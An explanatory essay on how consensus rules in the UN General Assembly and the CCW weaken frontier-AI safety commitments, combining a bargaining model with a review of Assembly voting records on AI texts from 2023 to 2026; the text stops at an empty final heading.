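# How consensus rules at the UN filter which AI safety commitments survive

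## How does the UN take decisions, and what does consensus mean there?

The United Nations General Assembly is the only UN body in which all 193 member states sit and vote as equals. It can take up almost any subject of international concern, including artificial intelligence. In 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly can decide by majority vote, but it usually decides by consensus, which means that states negotiate a text until nobody formally objects to it and the presiding officer then declares it adopted. Consensus affects what states can write about AI because a government that dislikes a phrase can threaten to break consensus over it.

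Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier-risk commitment is a promise by states to limit, test, report on or stop frontier AI because of severe risks, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. For example, states could promise that no developer on their territory may release a frontier model until an independent laboratory has tested whether it helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. They could also promise to report to an international body, within days, any case in which a frontier system escaped its operators' control, and to keep that system switched off until investigators know the cause. The definition excludes a pledge to fund AI training courses in poorer countries. It also excludes a rule on which targets an autonomous weapon may attack, because that rule concerns the use of force and applies even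 if the weapon runs on quite simple software.

### Votes and majorities

Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, each member of the General Assembly has one vote. Decisions on "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The article lists these as recommendations on international peace and security, elections to three UN councils, the admission, suspension and expulsion of members, the trusteeship system, and the budget. A simple majority decides everything else, including whether to add a new category to the two-thirds list. A resolution on AI and economic development would therefore need a simple majority, while one that recommended AI measures to maintain international peace would need two-thirds.

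Only states that vote yes or no count as "present and voting"; states that abstain do not. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a manual from UNITAR, the UN's training institute for diplomats, reprints a 1986 opinion in which UN lawyers explained this. If 60 states vote for a text, 25 vote against and the other 108 abstain, the text has 60 of 85 votes, about 71%. It reaches the two-thirds majority with the support of fewer than a third of the members. In a recorded vote, the UN also publishes how each state voted.

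Much of the General Assembly's work happens in six Main Committees, in which every member state can take part. The First handles disarmament, the Second economic matters, the Third social and human rights questions, the Fourth decolonisation and various political disputes, the Fifth the budget and the Sixth law. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who work in the UN's disarmament office, describe how differently the committees take decisions in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. At the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, the First Committee adopted 63 proposals, voted on 49 of them and held 160 votes on separate paragraphs. The Third votes on roughly a third of its texts, while the Second, Fifth and Sixth mostly work by consensus. A sponsor will therefore face more pressure to avoid a vote on a text about AI and development in the Second Committee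 than on one about military AI in the First, where a vote is likely.

### Consensus and unanimity

Consensus is the adoption of a text without a vote because no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman trace the wording to the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which uses the phrase "the absence of any formal objection". InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as a spoken or written statement in which a delegation tells the meeting that it objects to adoption. A delegation can therefore criticise a text without blocking consensus. Requesting a vote does block it. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the UN's guide for organisers of student simulations, notes that there is no consensus if 192 states accept a draft and the last one requests a vote.

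Unanimity means that every state present votes the same way, which can happen without consensus. Ebo and Prizeman recount that in 2018, states reviewing a UN programme against the illicit trade in small arms approved their final document by 98 votes to none. The vote was unanimous, but the document did not have consensus in the strict sense because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and forced votes on them first. States can also negotiate over the label. When Russia and Belarus distanced themselves from a 2023 set of guidelines on managing ammunition, the working group recorded that it had adopted its report "without a vote" and left out the words "by consensus".

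According to the UN guide, roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. The guide's reason is that the Assembly mostly cannot compel governments to carry out its recommendations, and a government that did not vote for a text is less likely to act on it. That is plausible, though the guide offers no data on whether states carry out consensus resolutions more often than other resolutions.

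### The path of a draft

A resolution usually begins with a sponsor, the state that writes the first full text for negotiation, called the zero draft. Sometimes, typically for a major declaration, the Assembly asks its president to lead the talks, and the president appoints one or more ambassadors as facilitators. Delegations go through the draft in informal meetings, where they can bargain but cannot take formal decisions. After each round, the sponsor or facilitator may circulate a revised text that shows what each delegation wants.

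The *GA Handbook*, a practical guide from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, illustrates this stage with an invented resolution on chocolate. The draft supports promoting Swiss chocolate for people's physical well-being. The European Union and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, want to delete "Swiss". South Korea wants to add "and mental" after "physical". The United States and Japan will comment on another paragraph after asking their health ministries. Square brackets in this example show which states proposed each change, but they more commonly mark wording that states have not agreed on. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal whose operative parts, which decide or recommend something, were all in square brackets by the fourth day of a five-day conference.

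If delegations cannot settle on new wording, they often fall back on agreed language, which means phrases that governments have already accepted in an earlier UN text. The Swiss handbook adds that such language carries more weight if the earlier resolution passed by consensus than if it passed by vote. This gives sponsors another reason to want consensus, because their wording will carry more weight when negotiators reuse it in later years.

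Once the text looks settled, the facilitator places it under a silence procedure, and it counts as agreed unless a government objects by a set deadline. The sponsor then formally submits, or "tables," the text, and the UN secretariat translates it into the six official languages. If carrying out the text would cost money that the budget does not cover, the Fifth Committee has to consider it before the full Assembly can adopt it. Drafts that go straight to the full Assembly follow this order, but in the Main Committees, sponsors usually table first and negotiate afterwards.

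At the meeting that acts on the draft, the chair assumes that no one wants a vote unless a state asks for one. States can also propose amendments, request a vote on a single paragraph, or move to stop consideration of the draft. A text that passes in a Main Committee goes on to the plenary, where the full Assembly takes the final decision. In one sitting on the Second Committee's recommendations, the Assembly adopted 39 resolutions, eight of them by recorded vote, according to a United Nations press summary.

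### Objecting without blocking

A state that does not block a text can still record its objections in an explanation of position, or in an explanation of vote if there was a vote. In 2013, for instance, France and the United Kingdom joined the consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development. They then told the First Committee that they questioned the resolution's central notion of a "symbiotic relationship" between disarmament and development.

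A state can go further by disassociating itself from a particular paragraph, or occasionally from a whole text. It declares that it does not accept the passage or regard itself as bound by any commitment in it, but it does not block adoption. In July 2025, for example, the United States disassociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on cybersecurity because they mentioned gender or the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

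Argentina was less specific in the Second Committee in 2025. The committee had about a dozen draft resolutions to consider, on subjects from commodities to sandstorms. Before it took up the first, the Argentine delegate disassociated the country from every paragraph in any of them that did not fit its foreign policy, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the meeting. Argentina would list the paragraphs later in a note to the chair. The delegate also recalled that Argentina had withdrawn from the Pact for the Future, a broad 2024 declaration, and from its annexes, including the Global Digital Compact, which deals with AI.

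At the same meeting, other delegations dissociated from individual paragraphs of a resolution on trade, even though the committee had put that resolution to a vote. India voted for it but dissociated from three paragraphs, and Russia voted for it but dissociated from one. The European Union's members abstained and dissociated from four.

Legally, a disassociation changes little, since the resolution was only a recommendation. But Ebo and Prizeman observe that negotiators are later less likely to treat wording as agreed language if a state has disassociated from the consensus behind it, and they warn that the practice may encourage an "à la carte" approach to agreements. It also makes the record harder to read. A resolution that passes without a vote after a statement like Argentina's is still recorded that way, so a reader has to check the minutes, or a letter to the chair, to find out who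 rejected which part.

### Resolutions and treaties

Article 10 of the Charter gives the Assembly the power to discuss and to "make recommendations". According to the 1986 legal opinion, a resolution generally does not legally bind even the states that voted for it. However, decisions on the UN's own budget, each member's share of the costs and internal administration bind every member, including those that voted no. The Assembly can also instruct the secretariat and create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up the Scientific Panel on AI on its own authority, but it cannot order any government to have an AI model tested. Among UN organs, only the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, can bind states in that way.

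A treaty creates legal duties, but only for the states that join it. The Assembly sometimes adopts the final text of a treaty by resolution, but this only fixes the wording. A state that joined the consensus on the text can still stay out of the treaty, or join it with a reservation that exempts the state from part of it.

For example, a resolution that "calls upon all states to ensure" testing of frontier models before release would address 193 states but oblige none of them. A treaty stating that "each party shall ensure" the same testing would oblige its parties, but if the countries where frontier developers work didn't join, the duty would apply to almost no frontier models.

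### Strict consensus

In the Assembly, a text that fails to win consensus can go to a vote, so one state can block consensus but cannot defeat the text alone. Other forums practise strict consensus, so one objecting state can stop a decision. The most important of these for AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for years. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties could not agree in November 2026 on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Five years earlier, Ireland had complained that consensus gave a veto to a small number of states, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

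The CCW's written rules are vaguer than its practice. The decision-making chapter of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) is a single sentence, Rule 34, under which the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". The rule doesn't set a voting majority or mention consensus. Article 8 doesn't use the word "consensus" either. Under that article, states adopt new protocols, the add-on treaties that regulate particular weapons, "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

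Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, analyzed these provisions on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) before a review conference that used the same rules. He accepted that a new protocol needs consensus but found no such requirement for lesser decisions, such as which of two competing drafts to work from. Some states had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 and accepted the text's adoption only because they had few objections to it. Caughley thought Article 8 was left ambiguous to accommodate them.

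That argument has not changed how the parties behave, and some of their later decisions make the requirement explicit. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons must "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", according to its mandate in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of the parties' annual meeting. A party can even hold up the rules of procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in 2024 Russia would confirm them only if the meeting restricted observers, and that the parties ended up meeting informally.

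A written right to vote would not necessarily change much. At review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance after efforts at consensus fail and 48 hours pass. According to Ebo and Prizeman, the parties have never used this right to adopt a decision, and several conferences have ended with no substantive outcome. The prevailing view among the parties is that an outcome without consensus would be politically weak.

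The CCW has one majority procedure. If a state proposes a new protocol in writing and a majority of the parties agree, which today means 65, the UN has to convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Negotiations could then start even if a few states objected. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing, urged governments to use this route if the November conference failed. Adopting the finished protocol is harder, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt it in the same manner as the Convention, which the parties take to mean by consensus.

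## Why does a consensus rule tend to weaken a text?

Governments often start from an ambitious draft and adopt a weaker text. This dilution can weaken the verbs, narrow the scope, reduce the legal force, limit an institution's powers, or remove deadlines and money. The proposed Global Pact for the Environment lost legal force. Its supporters wanted a binding treaty that would bring international environmental law into one framework, but World Politics Review reported that UN member states meeting in Nairobi in 2019 could agree only on a political declaration, to be ready by 2022. Consensus may not have caused that retreat, since many governments may have wanted a weak outcome anyway. A simple bargaining model helps to separate the effect of the decision rule from that of governments' preferences.

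### A model of bargaining over strictness

Suppose states are negotiating a text on frontier AI, and one number measures how strict it is. The status quo, with no commitment, is 0. Each state has a preferred strictness, x, and dislikes a text more the further it lies from x in either direction. A state with x = 4 is 4 units from both the status quo and a text of 8, so it will accept anything from 0 to 8 and reject anything stricter. In general, a state accepts any text from 0 to 2x, counting indifference at 2x as acceptance.

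Under consensus, a text passes only if no state objects, so the strictest possible text is twice the lowest x. Suppose nine states prefer strictness levels of x = 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The state with x = 1 rejects anything above 2, so the ceiling is 2, even though seven of the nine states want a text of at least 4. If the other eight states all came to prefer stricter texts, the ceiling would still be 2.

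The ceiling rises to 4 if the least willing state stands aside, rejecting the text for itself but letting the others go ahead. The state with x = 2 then becomes the limit. Under a two-thirds rule, with all nine states voting, six votes are enough. The six most willing states have an x of 5 or more, so the ceiling is 10.

| Decision rule | Strictest possible text | States that reject it |
|---|---|---|
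| Consensus | 2 | None |
| Consensus, with the least willing state standing aside | 4 | x = 1 |
| Two-thirds majority | 10 | x = 1, 2 and 4 |

These numbers are upper limits, and the actual text may well be weaker. Under consensus, all nine states prefer a text of 1 to anything below it, so the outcome should lie between 1 and 2, depending on who can make the last offer. Under the two-thirds rule, the state with x = 5 is no better off with a text of 10 than with no text, and it would vote for something milder if it had the chance.

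A majority can adopt a treaty text with a strictness of 10, but it cannot make the three states that voted no join the treaty. Suppose those three hold 80% of frontier computing power, the advanced chips on which developers train and run the most capable models. The treaty would then cover the other 20%, and its strictness times its coverage would be 10 × 0.2 = 2. The consensus text has a strictness of 2 and covers everyone, so it also scores 2, and the majority has gained nothing by voting. If the three states hold 70%, the voted text scores 3, and if they hold 90%, it scores 1. The comparison therefore depends on which states hold the chips as well as on how many vote yes. Similarly, if one state stands aside, a text with a strictness of 4 beats the consensus text only if that state holds less than half of the computing power.

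The model leaves out a lot. It puts strictness on a single scale, so states cannot trade a later deadline for stronger inspections. It assumes that governments know what they want, reveal it honestly and judge the text on its merits, without payments or threats. It also assumes that the world stays at 0 on the scale if talks fail, that states comply fully with a text they accept and ignore one they reject, and that no developer moves between the two groups of states.

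Multiplying strictness by coverage is also a crude way to score a safety rule, and it can mislead in either direction. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, a text that misses a fifth of the world's computing power may be worth much less than four-fifths of a universal one. But if a weak test never detects a dangerous capability, a universal text with a strictness score of 2 may be worth nothing.

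### The law of the least ambitious programme

The ceiling of 2x is a numerical version of an older argument. In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme". He argued that where governments can manage a shared problem only if all the significant parties agree, and where they judge each measure on its own merits, they will adopt only "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He assumed that governments act on the consequences they expect and care only about their own gains and losses. He accepted that arguments, payments or pressure can move a reluctant party, but thought that those who want new rules usually bear the burden of proof.

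Underdal later added that only pivotal parties, those the others cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force although the United States repudiated it, so even a superpower is not always pivotal. A country that hosts no frontier AI developer could stay out of a treaty on frontier AI without much reducing the treaty's coverage. Strict consensus, however, gives that country the same veto as the United States or China.

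A consensus rule also makes change harder in large forums. In the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, adding another actor whose consent is necessary never makes change easier and can make it harder. In the example above, a tenth state with x = 3 would change nothing, while one with x = 0.5 would cut the ceiling from 2 to 1. With 193 member states, the General Assembly is likely to include some government with a very low x on almost any subject.

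Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, accepted that this logic explains many weak environmental agreements but found several conditions under which it fails. The most important is that states already have a common rule, which usually stays in place if they fail to agree, so the veto protects it. Underdal's law fits a new subject, where each government goes its own way if talks collapse.

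Suppose the nine states already have a binding text of 5. The five states that want more will reject anything weaker, and the three that want less will reject anything stricter, so the text stays at 5. Similarly, once the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, any permanent member could veto their removal, just as any could have vetoed their adoption. Hovi and Sprinz give an example from the European Union, where a British proposal of 1996–97 to limit the effects of European Court of Justice rulings failed because treaty changes needed unanimity.

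A strict clause on frontier AI would therefore be hard to adopt under consensus but also hard to repeal. This protection against repeal is weaker if a state can withdraw from the treaty. In General Assembly resolutions, the habit of reusing agreed language offers some similar protection.

The order in which proposals come up also matters. Suppose two states, one with x = 3 and one with x = 5, each propose their ideal text, and both prefer either text to nothing. If the text of 5 comes up first, the less willing state blocks it, because it knows that the other will then accept 3. If the text of 3 comes up first, the more willing state blocks it, and the less willing state then accepts 5 because the only alternative is no text. A chair can use this effect by presenting a fairly strict compromise in the last hours of a conference. But no order of proposals would get the less willing state to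 accept a text of 7, because it would rather have no text.

### Power behind consensus

In the model, the state with x = 1 loses nothing by refusing. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, examined what happens when a state does lose something by refusing. He studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), which both worked by consensus. He distinguished law-based bargaining, in which governments rely on the procedural rules, from power-based bargaining, in which they use leverage from outside those rules. When bargaining is law-based, consensus produces roughly balanced outcomes that leave nobody worse off. Power-based bargaining gives some governments more weight, although every member keeps its formal right to object, so the outcome can be lopsided and some members may end up worse off than before.

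Steinberg found that governments launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining, and binding rules emerge only when a round closes. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda. He explained that powerful members accept a rule that gives everyone a veto because the process helps generate information they can use to set the agenda. He called the system "organized hypocrisy" because it treats states as formally equal while powerful states decide much of the substance.

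The end of the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO in 1995, shows how such leverage works. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT, so developing countries that rejected the new obligations would lose their old trading rights with the two largest markets. In the model, refusal no longer left a country at 0. If refusing is as bad for the state with x = 1 as a text of −3 would be, its fallback is 4 units from its ideal, and it will accept anything up to 5. The strongest text that can pass is then 4, the limit for the state with x = 2, unless the powerful states threaten that state too.

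Powerful states can also use their leverage to weaken a text. A large state that dislikes a draft can punish its sponsors, and it can hold out through a long dispute that would leave a small state isolated. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that consensus does not give WTO members equal influence, because they differ in their ability to maintain a veto. In trade, the biggest economies usually wanted new rules and could press for them by offering or withholding access to their markets. If the states with the most computing power are reluctant to accept rules on frontier AI, their leverage will instead keep the text weak.

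### Payments, linked issues and the threat of a vote

States that want a stricter text can pay the reluctant ones to accept it. For the state with x = 1, a text of 6 is 5 units from its ideal and the status quo is 1 unit away, so that state loses 4 units. The state with x = 2 loses 2. The other seven gain 36 units in total, enough to cover the 6 units of compensation. They could also compensate the losers from a text of 10, at which three states lose 16 units in total and the others gain 22. The total gain is largest at 6, however, where the nine states together are 30 units better off than with no text. Consensus with payments can therefore produce a much stricter text than consensus alone, if money can compensate states for a text stricter than they want.

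In practice, someone has to pay reluctant states to join, and each willing state would rather leave that to the others. A reluctant government also has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single multilateral agreement offers every state the same terms whatever its compliance costs, so it wastes inducements on states that would have joined for less. Separate deals with each state avoid this waste but take more negotiating.

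Payments to other states can also bring the most reluctant state to agree. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations under a unanimity rule, and Britain was the least ambitious member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated Britain's coalition partners until it stood alone. Britain could still have blocked the directive, but it gave way. The model does not account for this because its states do not mind being isolated.

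Governments can also link issues. Suppose the state with x = 1 loses 2 units from a text of 4. Adding a second clause that brings it 3 units, perhaps guaranteed access to computing capacity, makes the package worth accepting. Negotiators in the Uruguay Round linked issues on a large scale through the "single undertaking", which required members to accept nearly all the agreements as one package. CUTS's *Single Undertaking*, a study from an Indian research and advocacy group, describes linkage as a way to maximise leverage. But linkage is risky in a consensus forum, because a state that objects to one part can then hold up the rest.

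The threat of a vote takes away the reluctant state's fallback. Suppose the sponsors of a resolution have the votes to adopt a text of 10. The state with x = 1 can no longer get 0 by refusing. It now compares any compromise with 10 and, like the states with x = 2 and x = 4, would rather have 8. If the sponsors are willing to give up 2 units of strictness to avoid a divided vote, all nine states can settle on 8 by consensus. That text is four times as strict as the ceiling without the threat, though the record shows consensus in both cases.

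*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* recommends something similar for trade: members would still seek consensus, but with a "visible shadow of a vote" behind the talks. General Assembly negotiators already work under the threat of a vote, but parties to the CCW do not when they adopt a protocol. The threat depends on how many votes the sponsors have, and it loses force if everyone knows they will never call a vote, as at the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also works better for a resolution than for a treaty, because a state that loses a vote on a treaty can stay outside it and may even welcome limits that bind its competitors but not itself.

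### Breadth and depth

If reluctant states weaken a text, a smaller group without them could presumably write a stronger one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that lets every developer carry on as before has no depth, however many states ratify it.

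They argue that deeper treaties also need stronger enforcement, because cheating becomes more tempting as the required sacrifice grows. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and promise each other equal cuts. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its tariffs again. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that foresee cheating will therefore write shallow treaties even if nobody has a veto. This weakens the case for voting as well as the case for consensus, since the six states that adopt a text of 10 may not keep to it.

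Downs and colleagues suggested that a treaty limited to states with little reason to cheat might gain more in depth than it lost in membership, but they left open whether states have to choose between the two. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, answered that it depends on whether all members must adopt the same policy. If eleven states vote on one pollution limit for everybody, the outcome is the limit the middle state prefers. If only the five most willing states take part, the middle state among those five decides, and the limit is stricter. But if each state can have its own limit, there is no obvious reason why a willing state should pollute more because an unwilling one has joined.

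Gilligan illustrates this with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. If all five join a treaty with individual limits, the total falls to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its emissions only to 1.34, but three of the others cut theirs to 0.11. If the four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5, and the same three cut only to 0.33. The broader treaty is also deeper because the others value the fifth state's modest cut enough to make deeper cuts in return.

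The result depends on the generous assumption that if any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect and the talks continue, so no state can stay out while the others cut. The fifth state in the example would prefer to be left out. A real treaty usually enters into force once a certain number of states have ratified it, and the rest can then benefit without taking on its obligations.

For frontier AI, much would depend on how a treaty divided the duties. It could require strict testing in the few countries that host frontier developers and ask others only to report incidents and share information. As in Gilligan's case, a wide membership would not then have to weaken the tests. A single release standard for every country would be closer to the eleven-state vote. Governments that see AI as a race may also insist that their rivals accept the same limits, which would bring back the trade-off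 between wide membership and strict rules.

Other studies also find that the trade-off holds only in some conditions. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the usual version is too simple, because depth has several dimensions and a treaty can be demanding in one and lenient in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when a large group of states makes its first agreement, because their preferences differ widely, but they expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements. By that argument, a first treaty on frontier AI would face the trade-off. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* gives some support to starting small, because in its mathematical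 model of environmental treaties, a coalition that begins with few members can grow large over time.

### The case for consensus

One argument for consensus follows from the coverage calculation. The states that lose a vote and then stay out of the treaty may be the ones whose conduct matters most. If developers can move to countries outside the treaty, its coverage will shrink further after adoption. The talks needed for consensus also oblige sponsors to find out why each reluctant government objects, and some objections may be easy to resolve with a longer deadline or help with testing. Sponsors who need only two-thirds of the votes can ignore the remaining objections once they have enough support.

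Consensus also protects minorities. If all 193 states voted, 129 of them could adopt a text whose duties fell almost entirely on the few countries with frontier developers. A government in the majority would give up very little by voting yes. Consensus protects poorer countries too, since they could block a text that reserved advanced AI for the states that already have it. Steinberg's account shows that this protection is uneven in practice, because a poor state may not withstand the pressure to give way. Still, a formal veto gives it some bargaining power, whereas in a vote it would be only one of 193.

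Defenders of consensus also expect states to comply better with rules they have accepted. Some scholars of international law, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued in the 1990s that states generally keep their treaty commitments with little enforcement. In their view, violations mostly come from unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes outside a government's control. If that is right, a long negotiation that makes the wording clear and acceptable to everyone should improve compliance.

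Downs and colleagues reply that a high compliance rate may only show that the treaties ask for little. They give the example of a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts and finds equally few, although one district has cut its rehearsals by 75%. The official concludes that rehearsals do not matter, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, near-perfect compliance with a text of 2 is weak evidence of whether states would comply with a text of 6.

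Their example of a Mediterranean pollution plan shows how little broad agreement can achieve. Governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping and included no means of enforcement, and pollution then increased. Rules on oil tankers eventually worked better. For more than two decades, states limited oil discharges at sea, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 states switched to requiring special ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. Ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. This evidence supports making rules enforceable, whether or not states adopt them by consensus.

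Many governments that could vote evidently prefer to keep negotiating until they reach consensus. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce data on environmental agreements that compare the written decision rules with the ones states actually use. Consensus accounts for 20% of the written rules but 58% of the rules in use, while qualified majorities, such as two-thirds, fall from 22% to 8%. These figures fit two explanations. Governments may expect outvoted states to ignore the result, as defenders of consensus argue, or consensus may suit powerful states, as Steinberg argues.

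A better test would follow the same states on the same issue under two different rules. European rules on car exhausts come close. In the late 1980s, member states were negotiating under unanimity over whether to require catalytic converters, and the talks stalled over small cars. When majority voting replaced unanimity, an ambitious standard became possible, as the bargaining model predicts, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors helped. But European law, unlike a UN treaty, also bound the governments that had opposed the standard, so making it stricter didn't reduce the number of countries it covered.

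## What do the General Assembly's voting records on AI show?

Since 2023 the General Assembly has adopted some AI texts by consensus and others by recorded vote. The table lists the main decisions, with votes in the order yes, no, abstain. It leaves out the First Committee's texts of autumn 2026. The last row is a draft that the Second Committee approved in November 2026. The full Assembly would take it up in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

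| Date | Sponsor | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Austria | Autonomous weapons (78/241) | 152–4–11 |
| Mar 2024 | United States | Safe and trustworthy AI for development (78/265) | No vote |
| Jul 2024 | China | Building AI capacity in developing countries (78/311) | No vote |
| Dec 2024 | Austria | Autonomous weapons (79/62) | 166–3–15 |
| Dec 2024 | Netherlands, South Korea | Military AI (79/239) | 159–2–5 |
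| Jul 2025 | Tajikistan | AI and development in Central Asia | Adopted |
| Aug 2025 | Spain, Costa Rica (facilitators) | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (79/325) | No vote |
| Dec 2025 | Netherlands, South Korea | Military AI | 167–5–5 |
| Dec 2025 | Austria | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 |
| Dec 2025 | Mexico and others | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 |
| Feb 2026 | UN Secretary-General (list of nominees) | Appointment of the Scientific Panel | 117–2–2 |
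| Aug 2026 | Tajikistan | International day of trustworthy AI | Adopted |
| Nov 2026 (committee only) | Russia | The UN's role in civilian AI governance | 79–57–47 |

For Tajikistan's two resolutions, the table shows only that they passed. For the Russian draft, it uses the 47 abstentions reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which took its figures from the UN's press release. Kommersant counted 42 abstentions.

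Until the end of 2025, whether the Assembly voted on an AI text seemed to depend on its subject. It voted on every text about weapons but adopted the major texts on civilian AI without a vote, and in 2024 the United States and China backed each other's civilian resolutions. The route each text took may also have mattered, because the weapons texts came through the First Committee, where votes are routine, while the civilian ones went straight to the full Assembly. In 2026 the Assembly voted on civilian AI too, first on the members of the Scientific Panel and then on the Russian draft. That draft won 58% of the yes and no votes, enough for the simple majority it needs but short of two-thirds.

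No text in the table commits states to limit, test or stop frontier AI because of severe risks. The closest are a 2024 resolution that encourages testing before release and the 2025 resolution that set up a panel to assess risks. The Assembly has not yet voted on a commitment to address frontier risks, so any forecast of such a vote has to rely on votes on other subjects.

### Who votes no, and who changed sides

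Russia and North Korea voted against all five weapons texts of 2024 and 2025. The United States changed its position the most. In March 2024 it sponsored the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported as a milestone. It also voted for that year's texts on military AI and autonomous weapons. In December 2025 it voted against all three weapons texts, and in 2026 it voted against appointing the Scientific Panel and against the Russian draft.

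A few other states also changed position. Israel and Burundi joined the states voting against the text on military AI in 2025. India voted against the first text on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained on the second, and neither opposed nor abstained on the third.

China did not vote against any of the three weapons texts of December 2025 or the Scientific Panel, though it abstained on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents of the weapons texts and, except on the nuclear text, the abstainers. China and the United States, the two countries with the leading frontier developers, therefore voted differently, and the United States, which hosts most of those developers, became the most consistent opponent.

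### Reasons for voting against the weapons texts

The 2025 resolution on military AI only encourages governments to address the technology's opportunities and challenges, and arranges three days of informal talks in 2026, with a written summary by the UN's disarmament office. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation objected to where such talks might lead, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this objection with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. Russia has long held that talks on autonomous weapons belong in the CCW, where it can block decisions.

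Votes on single paragraphs also suggest that opponents disliked the process more than particular wording. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a list kept by a disarmament programme that monitors the committee, shows that the United States, Israel, Iran and Russia requested votes on all or part of the military AI text. The Assembly voted separately on 14 paragraphs. None received more than four no votes, and three received none, but five states then voted against the whole text.

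The resolution on nuclear command was stronger and lost far more support. The Assembly "demanded" in it that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until those weapons are eliminated. France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted no, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Another 44 states abstained.

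France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should make that decision. These votes therefore do not show that the nuclear powers want AI to decide on a launch. Klare reads the US vote as part of the same opposition to international control of AI. That explanation fits France and Britain less well, since neither opposed the resolution on military AI. They may have objected to the scope of the nuclear resolution, because command and communications systems include sensors and data links as well as the launch decision. Or they may have objected to the Assembly demanding anything about their arsenals.

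The two resolutions passed on the same day, and the one with the stronger verb got 49 fewer yes votes. This is at most weak evidence that stronger wording loses votes, because nuclear weapons divide the Assembly whether or not AI is involved. In 2025, for example, the yearly resolution on the nuclear ban treaty passed by 119 votes to 45.

Sponsors sometimes write a modest text even when they expect a vote. Austria's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons had ordered consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 version only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not say where or how. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) described this as a modest approach meant to show support for the CCW talks and criticized it for not reflecting most governments' wish for treaty negotiations. Six states still voted against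 the resolution. Austria could have won the vote with a more demanding text, but it apparently wanted the support of states that preferred to leave the matter to the CCW.

### The rise in recorded votes

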